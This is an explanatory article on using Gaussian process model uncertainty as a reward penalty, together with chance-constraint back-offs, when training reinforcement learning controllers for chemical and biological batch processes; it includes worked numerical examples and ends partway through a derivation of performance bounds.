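# Gaussian process uncertainty as a reward penalty for deploying learned control policies

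## Process models, learned policies and Gaussian processes

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to control something by trial and error, keeping the behaviour that earns a higher score. In chemical and biological manufacturing, the trials usually take place in a simulation, because trials on real equipment are expensive and sometimes dangerous. The trained controller is then used on a real plant, which the simulation only approximates. One way to make that step safer is to build the simulation from a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model that gives a variance with each prediction, and to subtract some of that variance from the score during training. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version of this method for batch processes and tested it on a simulated bioreactor.

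### Learning to control a batch reactor

A batch process turns a charge of material into product over a run of hours or days, then starts again. In a semi-batch process, the operator also feeds in material during the run. Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026), in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, simulate a typical case, a two-hour polymerisation in which the reactor temperature must stay within 2 °C of its setpoint. Such a reactor never reaches a steady state around which an engineer could simplify the equations. Plants also use batch units to make small quantities of many different products, and Tan and colleagues point out that the sales of such a product often cannot justify the cost of a detailed physical model.

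The operator of this reactor cannot let an untrained learning algorithm control the valves, because early in training it tries control moves more or less at random. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) lists process instability and operational hazards among the expected results. Even a failure that endangers no one spoils a batch, and Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, call the cost of collecting data this way prohibitive. One remedy in their survey is to train the algorithm at length on an approximate model and then briefly on the plant.

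The description of the problem needs a few terms. The *state* x is the list of quantities that describe the process at a given moment, such as a temperature and a concentration. The *control input* u is what the operator can set, such as a coolant flow or a feed rate. At each time step t the process moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and control input:

xₜ₊₁ ~ p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, uₜ)

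The rule is probabilistic because the same state and input can lead to different results. In a teaching example from Bloor and colleagues, a high coolant flow takes a reactor from medium to low temperature 90% of the time, and a disturbance leaves it at medium temperature the other 10%.

After each step the controller receives a *reward* R, a number that measures how well the process is meeting the operator's goal, for instance the mass of product at the end minus a penalty for wasted feed. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, G = Σₜ γᵗRₜ₊₁, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. A *policy* π is a rule that maps the measured state to a control input. In most work on this subject the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise J(π), the average return over many runs. Because the trained policy uses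 feedback, it can respond to disturbances, unlike a fixed recipe.

### Why training finds the model's errors

*Process-model mismatch*, or plant-model mismatch, is the difference between what a model predicts and what the real process does under the same state and control input. It can come from wrong parameter values, such as a growth rate that is 5% too high, or from equations that leave out a reaction or get its form wrong. Bloor and colleagues treat errors in the equations separately, as structural uncertainty. The mismatch varies with operating conditions, and a model fitted to plant records is usually most accurate near the conditions under which the plant has run. Mowbray and colleagues note that studies of reinforcement learning for process control have often tested a policy on the same model used to train it, which amounts to assuming no mismatch.

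Training makes mismatch more damaging because it searches for policies with high estimated returns, and so favours those whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose that twenty feeding schedules would each yield 10 kg of product, and that a model's estimates of those yields have random, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The highest of the twenty estimates will average about 11.9 kg, so whoever picks that schedule will expect almost 2 kg more product than it yields, even though the model is right on average. A reinforcement learning algorithm compares far more than twenty candidates, and each adjustment of the weights moves the policy further towards behaviour whose return the model overestimates.

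This is usually called *model exploitation*. *World Models* (2018), an early study of controllers trained inside a learned simulator, found that a controller could easily learn a policy that did well in the simulator but would fail outside it, usually because the policy visited states far from the training data. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the failure to distribution shift, since one policy generated the data but training queries the model at states that a different policy visits. The more the new policy differs from the old one, the less reliably the model's accuracy on the old data predicts its accuracy at the new states. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) reports the same problem in robotics, where it undoes much of the reduction in data that a learned model should bring.

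A better model helps, but it may have to be perfect before the problem disappears altogether. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition: a model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_model(π) > J_model(π′) while J_real(π′) > J_real(π).

An exploitable model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that when policies can change their rule from one time step to the next, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real process does, except in degenerate cases where all policies score the same. A model can still be exploitable when the search is limited to a short list of policies.

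These results prove only that a wrongly ranked pair exists. They do not establish how much the error reduces return or whether a given training run will end up at such a pair, and the proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas temperatures and flows vary continuously. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out a relaxed form of exploitation. Still, if some errors will always remain, it is useful to know where they are likely to be large.

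### Gaussian process regression

*Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), the standard textbook, defines a Gaussian process (GP) in its chapter *Regression* as a family of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian (normal) distribution. In regression, these variables are the values f(z) of an unknown function at different inputs z, so a GP is a probability distribution over functions. The modeller starts with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses which functions are plausible before any data arrive, and conditions it on the data to obtain a *posterior*.

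The prior needs an average, which modellers usually set to zero after standardising the data, and a *kernel* k(z, z′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. If z and z′ are close, the kernel is large, and a measurement at one says a lot about the other. Two common kernels depend only on the distance r between the inputs:

Squared exponential: k(r) = s² exp(−r²/2ℓ²)

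Matérn-5/2: k(r) = s² (1 + √5r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5r/ℓ)

The *signal variance* s² sets how far the function ranges from its average. The *length scale* ℓ is roughly how far an input must move before the function's value can change much. With several inputs, each usually gets its own length scale, since inputs such as temperature and feed rate have different units.

The choice of kernel is an assumption about the process. According to Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, the kernel determines almost everything about how a GP generalises beyond its data. Functions drawn from the squared exponential kernel are infinitely smooth, whereas those drawn from the Matérn-5/2 kernel can be differentiated only twice. Rasmussen and Williams relay the statistician Michael Stein's objection that infinite smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes. Tan and colleagues use the squared exponential,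 while Mowbray and colleagues chose the Matérn-5/2 after preliminary experiments on predictive accuracy.

Now suppose that there are N measurements y₁, …, y_N at inputs z₁, …, z_N, each equal to the true function value plus independent noise of variance σₙ². Let K be the N × N table of kernel values between the measured inputs, and k(z) the list of kernel values between a new input z and each measured one. With a zero prior mean, the posterior at z is Gaussian with

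mean μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

variance σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

The mean is a weighted combination of the observations. The variance is the prior variance k(z, z) minus the amount by which the observations reduce uncertainty at z.

With a single data point the matrices shrink to ordinary numbers. Take a squared exponential kernel with s² = 1 and ℓ = 1, and noise variance σₙ² = 0.01. At distance r from the data point the formula becomes

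σ²(r) = 1 − exp(−r²) / 1.01

The posterior variance at the measured point is 1 − 1/1.01, or about 0.01. One length scale away it is 1 − 0.368/1.01, or 0.64, and two length scales away it is 0.98, close to its value of 1 before any measurement.

| Distance from the data point, in length scales | Covariance with the data point | Posterior variance | Posterior variance with a Matérn-5/2 kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
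| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the measured value was 2, the posterior mean is 1.98 at the data point, 1.20 one length scale away and 0.27 two length scales away. Far from the data, the mean returns to the prior mean, which after standardising is the average of the training data. That prediction may look reasonable, and training a policy on the mean alone would ignore the lack of nearby data to support it.

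The measured value of 2 did not affect the variances. For fixed settings of the kernel and the noise, the posterior variance depends on the locations of the data points and not on the values measured there, as *Regression* also points out. Two measurements at the same point reduce the variance by the same amount whether they agree or contradict each other. The variance therefore measures distance from the data, as defined by the kernel, and does not respond directly to the model's errors.

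The observed values do have an indirect effect, through the settings. Modellers rarely know s², ℓ and σₙ² (the *hyperparameters*) in advance, so they choose the values that maximise the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the model assigns to the observed data after averaging over all functions:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σₙ²I| − (N/2) log 2π

The first term favours settings that fit the data well. The second penalises settings flexible enough to fit almost any data. The objective has many local peaks, so Mowbray and colleagues recommend starting the search from several points.

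The predicted variance depends strongly on the fitted length scale. In the one-point example, a length scale of 3 instead of 1 would lower the variance at distance 1 from 0.64 to 0.11, and a length scale of 0.3 would raise it to 1.00. *Regression* shows the effect on a full data set, generated with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When the length scale is fixed at 0.3, the fitted noise almost vanishes and the error bars widen rapidly between data points. When it is fixed at 3, the fit treats most of the variation as noise, with a standard deviation of 0.89. The marginal likelihood is clearly higher at the true settings in that case. The difference may be less clear for a plant with only a few recorded batches, and a length scale that is too long would give the GP a low variance where the data don't justify it. Whether the variance matches the size of real errors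 depends on further conditions on the kernel and the process.

### From one function to a model of the process

A single GP predicts a single number, and a reactor has several state variables. The common solution is to fit one GP per state variable. Every GP takes the same input, the current state and control input together, z = (x, u), and each predicts its own component of the next state. A recorded batch supplies the training data: each time step contributes one row, with the state and control input at that step on one side and the state at the next step on the other. Together the GPs form a *GP state-space model*:

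xₜ₊₁ ~ N(μ(zₜ), Σ(zₜ))

where μ lists the posterior means and Σ is a diagonal matrix of the posterior variances σ₁², σ₂² and so on. The zeros off the diagonal are a simplification. In a real fermentation, an error in predicted cell growth would probably go along with an error in predicted nutrient use, and separate GPs ignore the connection.

Simulating a whole batch requires feeding the model's predictions back in as inputs, so uncertainty at one step carries over to the next. Mowbray and colleagues handle this by sampling the next state from the posterior at each step. They add the sample to the data as though it were a noise-free measurement and condition the GPs on the enlarged data before the next step. A simulated batch that returned to the same input would therefore get the same prediction, so each run follows one consistent version of the process out of the many that the data allow.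 Tan and colleagues instead carry a mean and a variance forward with a linear approximation, which is faster but less exact.

Exact GP fitting takes time that grows with the cube of the number of data points, which rules it out for very large data sets. Batch plants, by contrast, have too little data. Tan and colleagues began with data from one run of their simulated reactor under a simple controller. They used the GPs for model predictive control, which re-optimises the planned control inputs at every step, and added the new data after each batch. After four batches the temperature-tracking error was 83% lower than in the first run, similar to that of a controller that used the true equations. The GPs had become accurate along the path the reactor followed, which was enough to control it well. Data from normal operation cluster along such paths, and the variance remains high elsewhere.

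All of this assumes that sensors measure every state variable. The term "GP state-space model" often has a wider meaning. In the general form set out by *The Use of Gaussian Processes in System Identification* (2019), a second function links the state to the measured output:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) + wₜ, yₜ = g(xₜ, uₜ) + εₜ

The state may be hidden, as when a reactor has a thermometer but no instrument for measuring concentration. The modeller must then infer the states and learn the functions together, because each task depends on the other. *Free-Form Variational Inference for Gaussian Process State-Space Models* (Fan, Bonilla and colleagues, 2023) describes this as computationally and statistically hard, because there are so many hidden values and each depends on the one before. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues,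 2025) assumes that the states are fully observed without measurement noise, a simpler case that it describes as common in learning-based control. Mowbray and colleagues also assume full measurement. On a plant without the necessary sensors, the variance formula above would omit the uncertainty about the state.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty in a prediction comes from randomness in the process, such as the disturbance that keeps the reactor warm one time in ten. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the true figure is one in ten or one in three, and is usually distinguished as the part that more information could reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) discusses this test and adds that the classification depends on the model. If the disturbance came from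 warm cooling water, for example, adding a sensor on the supply pipe would make some of the apparent randomness predictable.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that some epistemic uncertainty can be reduced only by data from a different source, however much one collects from the same source. The one-point GP is an example. A hundred repeat measurements at the same input cut the variance there from 0.01 to 0.0001, but one length scale away they cut it only from 0.636 to 0.632. A single measurement at that second input would reduce the variance there to about 0.01. Similarly, if a plant has run one recipe for ten years, more data from that recipe would do little to reduce uncertainty about the others.

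The formula for σ²(z) gives the *latent variance*, the uncertainty about the underlying function f. This uncertainty is epistemic, given the kernel and its settings. The variance of the next noisy measurement is σ²(z) + σₙ², where σₙ² is the noise variance. *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* (Bradford, Imsland and colleagues, 2019) adds the variance of random process disturbances in the same way. In the one-point example, adding the noise variance raises the three variances from 0.01, 0.64 and 0.98 to 0.02, 0.65 and 0.99. Noise of constant size adds the same amount everywhere, so it doesn't help identify where the model is reliable.

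Mowbray and colleagues write that their posterior expresses elements of both kinds of uncertainty. But the variance formula they print is for the latent function and has no noise term, so under that formula the penalty they subtract from the reward reflects ignorance about the process and not its randomness.

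## How model uncertainty becomes a penalty in the reward

Control engineers penalised controllers for leaving the data well before 2021, and some of the early methods explain choices in the later one.

### Earlier penalties for leaving the data

In *Empirical Model Based Control of Nonlinear Processes using Approximate Dynamic Programming*, Lee and Lee simulated a reactor that a controller had to move from a stable operating point to an unstable one. They fitted a neural network to 2,820 measurements from runs under a simple feedback controller. During the move, predictive controllers using this network took the reactor outside the region the data covered and controlled it badly there.

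Their remedy changed the *cost-to-go*, the total future cost expected from a given state, which is the return with its sign reversed. They estimated the density f(x) of the data around a state x by placing a Gaussian bump of width h on each nearby data point and averaging the bumps. To the cost-to-go they added

A · [(1/f(x) − c)/c]² if 1/f(x) > c, and 0 otherwise,

where c is a threshold and A a scale. With their settings, the penalty around an isolated data point is zero out to a distance of h, only 0.84 at 2h, and 200 at 3h, where they capped it. For comparison, the whole task cost 27.2 under their controller. It cost 43.8 under the best of three simple feedback controllers, and 42.0 and 165 under two predictive controllers that used the same network. These controllers also differ in how they plan, so the costs don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

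*Approximate dynamic programming-based approaches for input-output data-driven control of nonlinear processes* (2005) also used a penalty of this kind with Q-learning, which learns the value of each control input directly and needs no process model. Mowbray and colleagues cite the paper as one of the earliest works in process engineering on the safety of reinforcement learning in operation.

The width h has the same role as a GP's length scale, except that the user sets it by hand. With a GP, the posterior variance replaces the separate density estimate.

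In some control problems the variance enters the objective without anyone adding it. Murray-Smith and Sbarbaro (2002), in *Nonlinear Adaptive Control Using Nonparametric Gaussian Process Prior Models*, designed a controller to keep an output y close to a target y*, with the expected squared error as its cost. For any random y with mean μ and variance σ²,

E[(y* − y)²] = (y* − μ)² + σ²

so a controller that minimises the left side also minimises the variance. The authors stress that they had not "added" the variance term, and that most earlier work had ignored it.

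Suppose the target is 1.2 for the one-point GP from the previous section, which has a measured value of 2. One length scale from the data point, the predicted mean is 1.20, on target, but the variance, and therefore the expected squared error, is 0.64. At the data point, the predicted mean misses the target by 0.78, yet the expected squared error is slightly lower, at 0.62. The expected squared error falls to 0.53 half a length scale from the data point. The best choice is therefore a compromise between hitting the target and staying near the data. Murray-Smith and Sbarbaro started their simulation with only two data points, and the variance made the controller cautious at first and less so as measurements accumulated.

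If a plant's reward is proportional to the amount of product, the expected reward depends only on the mean prediction, so an uncertain 12 kg earns the same expected reward as a certain 12 kg. Averaging over the model's uncertainty then gives the policy no reason to avoid uncertainty at that step, and the designer has to add a variance penalty.

*Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* added an uncertainty penalty, η·tr(Σ), to the cost of a controller that maximised the final concentration of product in a bioreactor. The trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ, which are the variances of the predicted states. Because computing the variance took a lot of computation, the controller included it only for the next step, with η = 15. The study found that this was often enough, since the controller re-optimised after each measurement. Mowbray and colleagues,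 two of whom had worked on that study, moved the term into the reward of a reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Simulating batches from the Gaussian process

The method trains the policy on batches simulated with a GP state-space model, each starting from a random initial state. It draws each next state from the posterior and adds it to the data before simulating the next step. The kernel settings stay the same throughout.

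Ideally, one would simulate with a complete function drawn from the GP, which is a full set of process equations. *Prediction with Approximated Gaussian Process Dynamical Models* (2020) points out that such a function is an infinite-dimensional object. But a batch visits only a finite number of inputs, so it is enough to draw the function's values at those inputs one at a time, with each draw conditioned on the previous ones.

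Many simulations skip the update and treat each step's error as independent of the last. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, found that this can seriously understate the uncertainty. One of their examples is the process

xₜ₊₁ = 0.95xₜ + θ + wₜ

where w is random noise and θ is an unknown constant. After six steps from a known state, the constant has shifted the process by 5.3θ. A simulation that draws a new θ at every step lets positive and negative values partly cancel, and the standard deviation that θ contributes is then only 2.2 times its own. A real model error is more like the constant. If a model overestimates growth on Monday, it will probably overestimate it under similar conditions on Tuesday.

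The drawback is that computing time grows with the cube of the number of steps. This is manageable for a batch with a handful of control decisions. For longer runs, Hewing and colleagues describe a faster method that approximates the function with a limited number of simpler functions.

### The penalised reward

At each simulated step, the method replaces the ordinary reward R with

Rₜ₊₁ − tr(ζΣ(zₜ)) − ρ‖max(0, Aᵀxₜ₊₁ + εₜ − b)‖ₚ

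The middle term is the uncertainty penalty. Since ζ and Σ are diagonal, it equals ζ₁σ₁²(zₜ) + ζ₂σ₂²(zₜ) + …, with one weighted variance for each state variable, evaluated at the current state and control input.

The last term covers the plant's constraints, written as linear limits, Aᵀx ≤ b, such as a limit on biomass concentration. The margin εₜ, called the back-off, makes each limit stricter than the real one. If the next state is within the stricter limits, the term is zero. Otherwise, it is the weight ρ times the p-norm of the excesses (their sum if p = 1, or the square root of the sum of their squares if p = 2).

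In their bioreactor study, Mowbray and colleagues set ρ to 34 and the uncertainty weight for each state variable to

ζⱼ = 300/vⱼ

where vⱼ is the variance of that variable in the training data. Dividing by vⱼ removes the units, without which a change from grams to milligrams would multiply the penalty by a million. If the GP's standard deviation for one variable is a tenth of that variable's spread in the data, the penalty is 300 × 0.01 = 3 for that step. The final policy earned a return of about 15 over a whole batch, so an input of that kind would cost a fifth of it. Where the GP knows nothing, the penalty is roughly 300 per variable.

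The paper recommends large values for both weights, citing a textbook on numerical optimisation. This advice makes sense for constraints, because a penalty on violations is zero for any policy that respects the limits. Under suitable conditions, a large enough weight therefore gives the same solution as enforcing the limits exactly. The posterior variance, however, is above zero at any relevant input because the data are finite and noisy, so raising its weight ζ always changes the balance between yield and certainty. With a very large ζ, the policy would mostly choose the best-measured inputs, which means repeating past batches whether or not they went well.

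The penalty is meant to change the optimal policy. Researchers who modify a reward to speed up learning (*reward shaping*) usually choose modifications that leave the optimal policy unchanged, but Mowbray and colleagues describe their modification as "policy varying". Because the penalty changes only the reward, any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it.

### A choice between two actions

In the one-point GP, suppose that one action keeps the process at the measured input, where the variance is 0.01, for a predicted reward of 10. A second action moves it one length scale away, where the variance is 0.64, for a predicted reward of 12. Without a penalty, training favours the second. With a weight ζ on the variance, the comparison is between

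10 − 0.01ζ and 12 − 0.64ζ

and the preference changes when ζ reaches 2/0.63, or about 3.2.

A designer could also penalise the standard deviation, with a multiplier κ. The standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.8, so the preference changes when κ reaches 2/0.7, or about 2.9. The two thresholds are close only because the variances in this example are not far below 1. The two penalties differ greatly when uncertainty is small. With both weights at 3, the penalty at the measured input is 0.03 on variance and 0.3 on standard deviation. A variance penalty therefore barely distinguishes inputs with low uncertainty from those with very low uncertainty. The standard deviation also has the same units as the prediction error, so it is easier to relate to the theory of when a penalty guarantees real performance.

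Neither form can grow without limit. Far from the data the posterior variance levels off at the prior variance, which is 1 here, so the penalty never exceeds ζ. A third action, far from all data, could have a predicted reward of 15 that is entirely false:

| Action | Predicted reward | Variance | Penalised reward, ζ = 2 | ζ = 4 | ζ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the data point | 10 | 0.01 | 9.98 | 9.96 | 9.94 |
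| One length scale away | 12 | 0.64 | 10.72 | 9.44 | 8.16 |
| Far from all data | 15 | 1.00 | 13.00 | 11.00 | 9.00 |

A weight of 4 is enough to reject the second action, but the third still scores highest. Rejecting the third requires a weight above 5/0.99, or about 5.1. In general, an action with a false reward is chosen over the safe one if its reward is higher by more than ζ times the difference in variance, and that difference can't exceed the prior variance. Lee and Lee's penalty also had a cap, but they set it themselves.

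Far from the data, GP predictions return to the data's average. This rules out the wildest extrapolations, but the average can still be far too optimistic. If heavy overfeeding would kill a culture, and no recorded batch was fed nearly that much, a GP would still predict a roughly average amount of product. The designer therefore needs some idea of the largest plausible overestimate before choosing the penalty weight ζ. The bioreactor study used a weight of 300 with a return of about 15, so the cap on the penalty was probably not a concern there.

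### Training the policy

Mowbray and colleagues trained the policy with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps in the batch. During training, it outputs a probability distribution over control inputs so that it tries different ones.

In each round, the computer simulates 200 batches with the current policy and calculates the penalised rewards. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return from each state. A control input's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. PPO raises the probability of inputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. To prevent a few lucky batches from changing the policy too much, its objective gives no further gain for moving a probability more than 20% from its value at the start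 of the round. Training ends when the average penalised return changes by less than 0.001 from one update to the next. After that, the controller always applies the most probable input.

The advantage covers the rest of the batch, so a control input is also penalised for the uncertain states it leads to later. The predictive controller with η = 15 accounted for the variance only one step ahead. A reinforcement learning policy can learn to avoid a feed rate on day one that would take the culture into unfamiliar conditions on day four.

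The training objective also included a small bonus for randomness in the policy, which the authors found particularly helpful. They suggest that the reward changes abruptly at the constraint boundary, which can leave training stuck at a poor solution.

### Back-offs

A batch also has to stay within its limits, and maximizing the average return doesn't control how often batches violate them. The requirement in the 2021 paper is a joint chance constraint, which means that all constraints must hold throughout a batch with probability at least 1 − α. In the bioreactor study, α was 0.001, which allows one failed batch in a thousand.

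To turn this into a margin, the method first divides the permitted risk. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. With three constraints, the method therefore allows each a risk of

ι = 0.001/3 ≈ 0.00033

It then uses the Cantelli-Chebyshev inequality, which limits how often any random quantity Z with a finite variance can exceed its mean by δ or more:

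P(Z − E[Z] ≥ δ) ≤ Var(Z)/(Var(Z) + δ²)

Setting the right side equal to ι and solving for δ gives the back-off for constraint j at time t:

εⱼ,ₜ = √((1 − ι)/ι) · √(AⱼᵀΣAⱼ)

The first factor is √2999, or about 55, and the second is the standard deviation of the constrained quantity, which the paper takes from the GP model. The back-off is therefore about 55 standard deviations.

For a normal distribution, a risk of 0.00033 corresponds to 3.4 standard deviations. The inequality gives 55, which is 16 times as many, because it has to hold for every distribution, including one that almost always takes the same value and very rarely takes an extreme one. The GP's prediction for a single step is normal, so using the inequality discards what the model provides about the distribution's shape. After several steps of a nonlinear process the distribution is no longer exactly normal, but it would have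 to be very unusual to need 55 standard deviations. The polymerisation reactor in the previous section had to stay within 2 °C of its setpoint. If its predicted temperature had a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the inequality would give a back-off of 5.5 °C and no temperature would satisfy the stricter limits, whereas a normal distribution would need a back-off of 0.34 °C.

In another respect, the formula is not strict enough, because it divides the risk among the constraints but not among the time steps, and each constraint has to hold at every step. The bioreactor study has three constraints and six steps, so applying Boole's inequality to every combination of constraint and step would reduce ι to 0.001/18. The back-off would then be 134 standard deviations, or 3.9 if the distribution is normal.

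Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is known to produce over-cautious policies. They multiply each back-off by a factor ξⱼ between 0 and 1:

εⱼ,ₜ = ξⱼ · √((1 − ι)/ι) · √(AⱼᵀΣAⱼ)

A factor of 0.062 gives the 3.4 standard deviations of the normal distribution. So in practice the tuned multiplier determines the margin, and the inequality mostly determines the scale on which to search for it.

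Earlier methods from overlapping groups of researchers used simulations to set the margins. In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020), Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues simulated many batches and recorded how close each came to a limit. They set the initial back-off to the distance between the average and a high percentile of those values, so it reflected the actual shape of the distribution. Mowbray and colleagues replaced that step with the formula, and call this the primary novelty of their work.

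*Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, by Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, tests back-offs without any penalty on model uncertainty. They trained a controller for a simulated bioreactor with randomly varying parameters. The controller broke a constraint in 82% of batches without back-offs and in 1% with them, while the final product concentration fell only from 0.169 to 0.166. They tuned the back-offs on the same simulation they used for the test, so the result covers random variation in a known process but not errors in the model. Still, any study that combines back-offs with an uncertainty penalty has to allow for how much the back-offs alone might achieve.

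### Tuning the multipliers

Each set of multipliers leads to a different policy, which must be trained before the set can be scored, so every trial takes a lot of computation. Mowbray and colleagues use *Bayesian optimization*, a search method for such cases. It fits a separate GP to the results so far, with the multipliers as inputs and the score as output. It then tries the multipliers with the largest expected improvement on the best score, which tend to lie in promising or unexplored areas. To save time, each training run starts from a policy already trained with PPO without constraints.

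High variance in the GP process model is a reason to avoid a region, but high variance in the GP used to search for multipliers is a reason to try values there, since a bad trial only wastes computing time.

The score for a policy, which the search tries to maximise, is

(J − 0.1σ_J) · exp(−(F − 0.999)²)

J is the average return without penalties, and σ_J is the standard deviation of that return across batches. F is a cautious estimate of the probability that a batch satisfies all constraints. The method simulates many batches on the GP model, counts those without a violation, and uses the lower end of a confidence interval for this probability as F.

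This score gives little weight to the constraints. A policy with F = 0.90 has a hundred times the permitted failure rate, but its exponential factor is exp(−0.0098), or about 0.99. It would beat a fully compliant policy if its return were just over 1% higher. A policy that always broke a constraint would still keep 37% of its score. The method returns the multipliers that scored best without rejecting any whose F is too low, so a user would have to check F separately. The paper's formula includes a coefficient, which is set to 1 here. Raising it makes the factor stricter, but the authors warn that high values make the search harder.

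The number of simulated batches also matters. At 95% confidence, it takes about 3,000 batches without a violation to support a claim of 99.9% constraint satisfaction. All of these batches come from the GP. *Stochastic data-driven model predictive control using Gaussian processes* states that its own, similar guarantee holds if the GP correctly describes the uncertainty about the plant. Tuning can make a policy safe across the processes that are plausible under the GP, but it uses no information about any others.

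### Which variance the penalty uses

The matrix Σ determines the uncertainty penalty, the spread of the simulated batches and the size of the back-offs. A variance that suits one of these can be wrong for another.

The printed variance formula has no noise term. This does no harm to the penalty, since constant noise would add the same total to every policy's penalty in batches of fixed length. It could matter a lot for the back-offs. After a hundred measurements at one input, the one-point GP has a standard deviation of 0.01 there, while new measurements still vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. A margin calculated from the first figure is ten times too small for the second. If the noise is only sensor error, the true state doesn't vary in this way and the smaller figure is correct. In the bioreactor study, though, the training data came from a process whose parameters varied at random,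 so some of what a GP would treat as noise was real variation. Tuning would not reveal the problem if the simulated batches also lacked this noise. The simulations of Hewing and colleagues add a variance for random disturbances, and the code behind the 2021 results may have done so too, even though the printed formula does not.

Another difficulty is that the simulation procedure adds imagined states to the data, which lowers the variance at nearby inputs without any new real measurements. Suppose a simulated batch reaches an input where the variance is 0.64, one length scale from the only real measurement. The method draws the next state and stores it as a noise-free measurement. If the following input is half a length scale further out, its variance is 0.90 given the real data alone, but 0.15 when the imagined point is included. If it is a tenth of a length scale further out, the variance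 falls from 0.70 to 0.005.

The smaller variance is the correct one for drawing the next state, since it keeps the simulated process consistent with itself. It is the wrong measure of uncertainty about the plant, because the simulation adds no information about the plant. If the penalty used it, a policy could enter unexplored territory, receive one large penalty and then stay there with almost no further penalty. The paper's equation for the reward does not specify which data the variance depends on, and its simulation algorithm computes only the smaller variance. Calculating the penalty from the original data would solve the problem but require a second variance calculation per step. The problem is less severe when control inputs change a lot between steps, and more severe in processes with frequent, small adjustments.

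Finally, Σ is the variance of a single step, and the penalty adds up these variances over the batch. The sum is not the uncertainty of the final result. Suppose a culture grows by half at each of six steps, and the model makes an error in the biomass at the first step. The next five steps multiply the error by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and its variance by about 58. An equal error at the last step is not multiplied, but the penalty is the same for both apart from a small discount. Errors that persist from step to step also add up faster than independent ones, as in the example with the constant θ.

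The simulated batches include this accumulated uncertainty, so their outcomes spread out over time. PPO maximises the average return, which the spread does not directly affect. The spread influences training mainly through the constraints, because some of the batches cross a limit and lose reward when they spread out. The term 0.1σ_J in the tuning score also gives the spread a small weight, but only when choosing between finished policies.

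### Overlap between the penalty and the back-offs

Both protections increase with the same variance, so an uncertain input near a constraint reduces the reward twice. Mowbray and colleagues expect this double penalty in some cases and write that it may lead to over-penalisation and conservative policies.

With the study's weights, model uncertainty can produce a large penalty. For a state variable whose variance in the data is 1 and whose upper limit is 1 unit above its predicted value, a GP standard deviation of 0.1 gives an uncertainty penalty of 3. The full back-off is 5.5 units, so the predicted state exceeds the stricter limit by 4.5 units, and the constraint term is 34 times this excess, or about 152. With a multiplier of 0.062, the back-off shrinks to 0.34 units and the constraint term is zero.

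The back-off may count the uncertainty again. Its derivation requires a margin between the limit and the *expected* state, but the reward formula applies that margin to each simulated state, which already varies around the expected one. A batch that happens to drift towards a limit is therefore penalised for both the drift and the margin meant to allow for it.

The paper suggests that tuning the multipliers may reduce the overlap. The search adjusts ξ but leaves ζ fixed, so it can narrow back-offs that are too wide but can't correct a ζ that is too high. In that case, the policy will stay close to past batches whatever the multipliers, even where no constraint is near. The overlap also makes it hard to tell which protection made a result safe. Measuring what the uncertainty penalty contributes would require training a second policy with ζ = 0, tuning its back-offs from scratch, and comparing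 the two policies on a process that differs from the model.

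## When the penalty guarantees performance on the real process

If the penalty lowers a policy's simulated return by at least as much as the model's errors could reduce it on the real process, the policy is guaranteed to earn at least the penalised return there, and training raises that minimum. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) works out when this holds in offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded data without trying actions on the real system. The argument covers any model with a bound on its error, so it can be applied to a GP.

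### From prediction errors to lost return

Imagine a batch whose first few steps run on the model and whose remaining steps run on the plant, with the same policy throughout. With no steps on the model, the average return is J_real, and with every step on the model it is J_model. Moving one more step from the plant to the model changes a single prediction of the next state, after which both versions continue on the plant from slightly different states. Let V(x) be the average return that the policy would earn on the plant from state x onwards. Adding up the changes gives

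J_model(π) − J_real(π) = Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ E[V(x′_model) − V(x′_real)]

where x′_model and x′_real are the next states that the model and the plant would produce from the same state and control input. The average E is over the states that the policy visits in the model. The formula assumes that the reward function is known, and in a batch of fixed length V also depends on the time left.

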